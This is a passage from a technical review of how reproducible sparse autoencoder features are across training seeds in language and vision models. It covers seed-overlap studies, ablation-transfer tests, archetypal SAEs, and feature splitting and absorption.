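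Some of the trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the random ones. In layers 5 and 7, many trained features were ambiguous, and the paper calls the distinction "not always sharp". It reports no ratings or scores for these galleries, so the claim that random dictionaries look nearly as interpretable has much better support for text than for images. A simple way to measure the difference would be to have people rate a mixture of trained and random galleries without telling them which is which.

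### How many features return with another seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models using the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Because an SAE's features have no fixed order, they matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

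Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found that over 90% of features were shared.

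Features found in only one of the two SAEs could still be interpretable. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE had an unrelated description. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a good description does not guarantee that a feature would appear again in another training run.

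#### Do matching features in vision models do the same thing?

Two features with the same direction can be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. He trained five SAEs on patch vectors in each of three settings, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, and sampled 128 features from each SAE. For every feature and its match in each of the other four SAEs, he did the following:

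1. Subtract the first feature's contribution from the vectors of one layer, run the later layers and record the change in the model's output, $\delta_1$.
2. Do the same with the matching feature, which gives $\delta_2$.
3. Compute the error, with both sums taken over the same held-out images:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_2 - \delta_1 \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

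| Setting | Features in the SAE | Active per vector | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained features. This is good evidence that the passing pairs reflect the vision model and its images rather than the seed. With 6,144 features instead of 3,072 at DINOv2's layer 11, only 41% of pairs passed, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less.

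Similar directions were not enough. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar directions and similar encoder weights failed. Li shows why with a formula for the error at the layer where the features are removed:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. If the directions are nearly identical ($c = 0.95$), the strengths are equal ($r = 1$) and the activations are only moderately similar ($\rho = 0.8$), the error is 0.48, almost twice the limit. Two such features could easily get the same label from their directions but appear in the lists of different photographs.

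Li trained these SAEs on only 4,000 images, so SAEs trained on millions of images may be more or less stable. He also sampled features from the whole dictionary. An image's strongest features may reappear across seeds more often than the average feature, since Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most active features were stable across seeds while rarer ones changed.

### Keeping the dictionary close to real images

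*Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares five dictionary-learning methods on four vision models and reports that small changes to the training images can change a standard SAE's dictionary considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the embeddings less well.

A standard SAE can put its directions anywhere in the embedding space. An archetypal SAE must build each one as a weighted average of embeddings from the data:

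$$d_k = \sum_i w_{k,i}\,a_i, \qquad w_{k,i} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_{k,i} = 1$$

where $a_i$ is the embedding of a real image or patch. A "terrier" direction could be 70% of one terrier's embedding and 30% of another's. The dictionary then can't drift into regions where there are no data, which leaves less freedom for different training runs to reach different results. The constraint applies only to the decoder, so it works with TopK, JumpReLU and other types of SAE, and the paper reports that it reduces the instability.

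However, an average of real embeddings is not necessarily meaningful. For example, the average of a terrier embedding and a fire engine embedding also satisfies the constraint. According to Li, a later analysis by Brzozowski and Chung traced the stability of archetypal SAEs to how they are initialised and how stability is measured.

Two dictionaries can agree because their training started from the same initial weights. Another group had matched features between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in that collection had started from the same seed, so the matches probably depended partly on the shared seed. In the extreme case, a dictionary of fixed random directions would be perfectly stable but meaningless.

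### Splitting and absorption

Some differences between dictionaries come from feature splitting and feature absorption. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from language models. A "mathematics" feature can split into "algebra", "geometry" and others. A feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short", because a feature for that word has absorbed the signal.

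The sparsity rules encourage both. Suppose a terrier's embedding consists of a general dog part with strength 4 and a breed-specific part with strength 3 at right angles to it. These three codes all reconstruct it exactly:

| Code | "Dog" activation | "Terrier" activation | Active features | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Partial absorption | 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6 |
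| Full absorption | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

From top to bottom, the direction of the "terrier" feature includes more of the general dog part. An L1 penalty favours full absorption because it has the smallest sum, and TopK favours it because absorption frees a place for another feature. Jin and colleagues prove this preference in general for a pair of features. According to their review of earlier work, absorption affects hundreds of language-model SAEs.

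#### What a reader would get wrong

With full absorption, "dog" is missing from the feature list for a photograph of a dog. This is easy to notice if the absorbing feature is labeled "terrier", but it might have a less helpful label, such as "wiry fur", and a reader could then think the photograph shows a rug. Someone who used the "dog" feature to search a photo collection would miss the terriers. Partial absorption is harder to spot, because "dog" is still in the list but ranks lower than it should.

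Splitting causes different mistakes. Suppose a dictionary has features for "terrier" and "spaniel" but none for dogs in general. Each photograph's list of features looks correct, but someone who compares a terrier with a spaniel will find no feature in common. They might conclude that the vision model represents the two as unrelated, even though their embeddings could be very similar.

Splitting can also make a model's categories look finer than they are. A reader who sees "terrier" may think the vision model treats terriers as a separate group, when a smaller dictionary would have described the same embedding as "dog". The level of detail in the list depends partly on how many features the SAE has.

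Comparing a feature's activation with how far the embedding extends along that feature's direction gives a quick check for absorption in a single image. In the example, the "dog" activation is zero, but the embedding still extends 4 units along the "dog" direction. This suggests that another feature has absorbed "dog", but doesn't prove it, because an overlapping direction such as "wolf" could produce the same result.

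#### Training against it

Jin and colleagues trace both problems to sparsity rules that apply to each input separately. They add a penalty for pairs of features with similar directions. For each feature in a pair, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations across a batch, then add the two results. Suppose two photographs each show a dog, represented by an activation of 4. If one "dog" feature activates on both, the penalty is $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}$, or about 5.7. If a separate feature activates on each, the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. An L1 penalty would be 8 in both cases. The method reduced splitting and absorption in language models without making the reconstructions worse, but Jin and colleagues did not test it on images.

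### Can two different lists both be right?

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the embedding space even when its features are unstable, and think that its categories can be divided further. On this view, "dog", "terrier" and "wire-haired terrier" can all be correct descriptions of one photograph. They reject the idea that an SAE gives a complete and unique list of the features a model uses.

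Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for a version of this defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features contributed most to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little individual effect and often responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features covered the same small subspaces (sets of a few dimensions) in each run, though each SAE divided those subspaces into different features.

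For example, suppose dogs' coats vary in two dimensions, length and curliness. One SAE might have features for "long coat" and "curly coat", and another for "long curly coat" and "long straight coat". For a dog whose coat measures 3 in each dimension, the first SAE lists both of its features with an activation of 3, and the second lists "long curly coat" with an activation of 4.2. Neither list is wrong, and a reader could conclude from either that the embedding contains information about the coat, but not that the vision model has a separate category for long curly coats.

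Li's experiment limits this defence in vision models. If one SAE had only divided another's feature into pieces, adding up the right pieces should have the same effect as the original feature. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each original feature. In the setting with 3,072 features, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560. Among pairs with poorly matching features, at most 11 passed in any setting. So a reader usually can't translate one SAE's features into the other's by adding them up. The two SAEs could still describe the same subspace, because a feature that is active only on long curly coats is not a weighted sum of one for length and one for curliness.

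Korznikov and colleagues' more basic objection is that people label, edit and interpret features one at a time, so it doesn't help them much if only groups of features are meaningful. They also found that groups gave trained SAEs only a modest advantage. When a classifier could use the five best features for a concept, it was 2.6 to 7.1 percentage points more accurate with trained SAEs than with the best partly frozen baseline.
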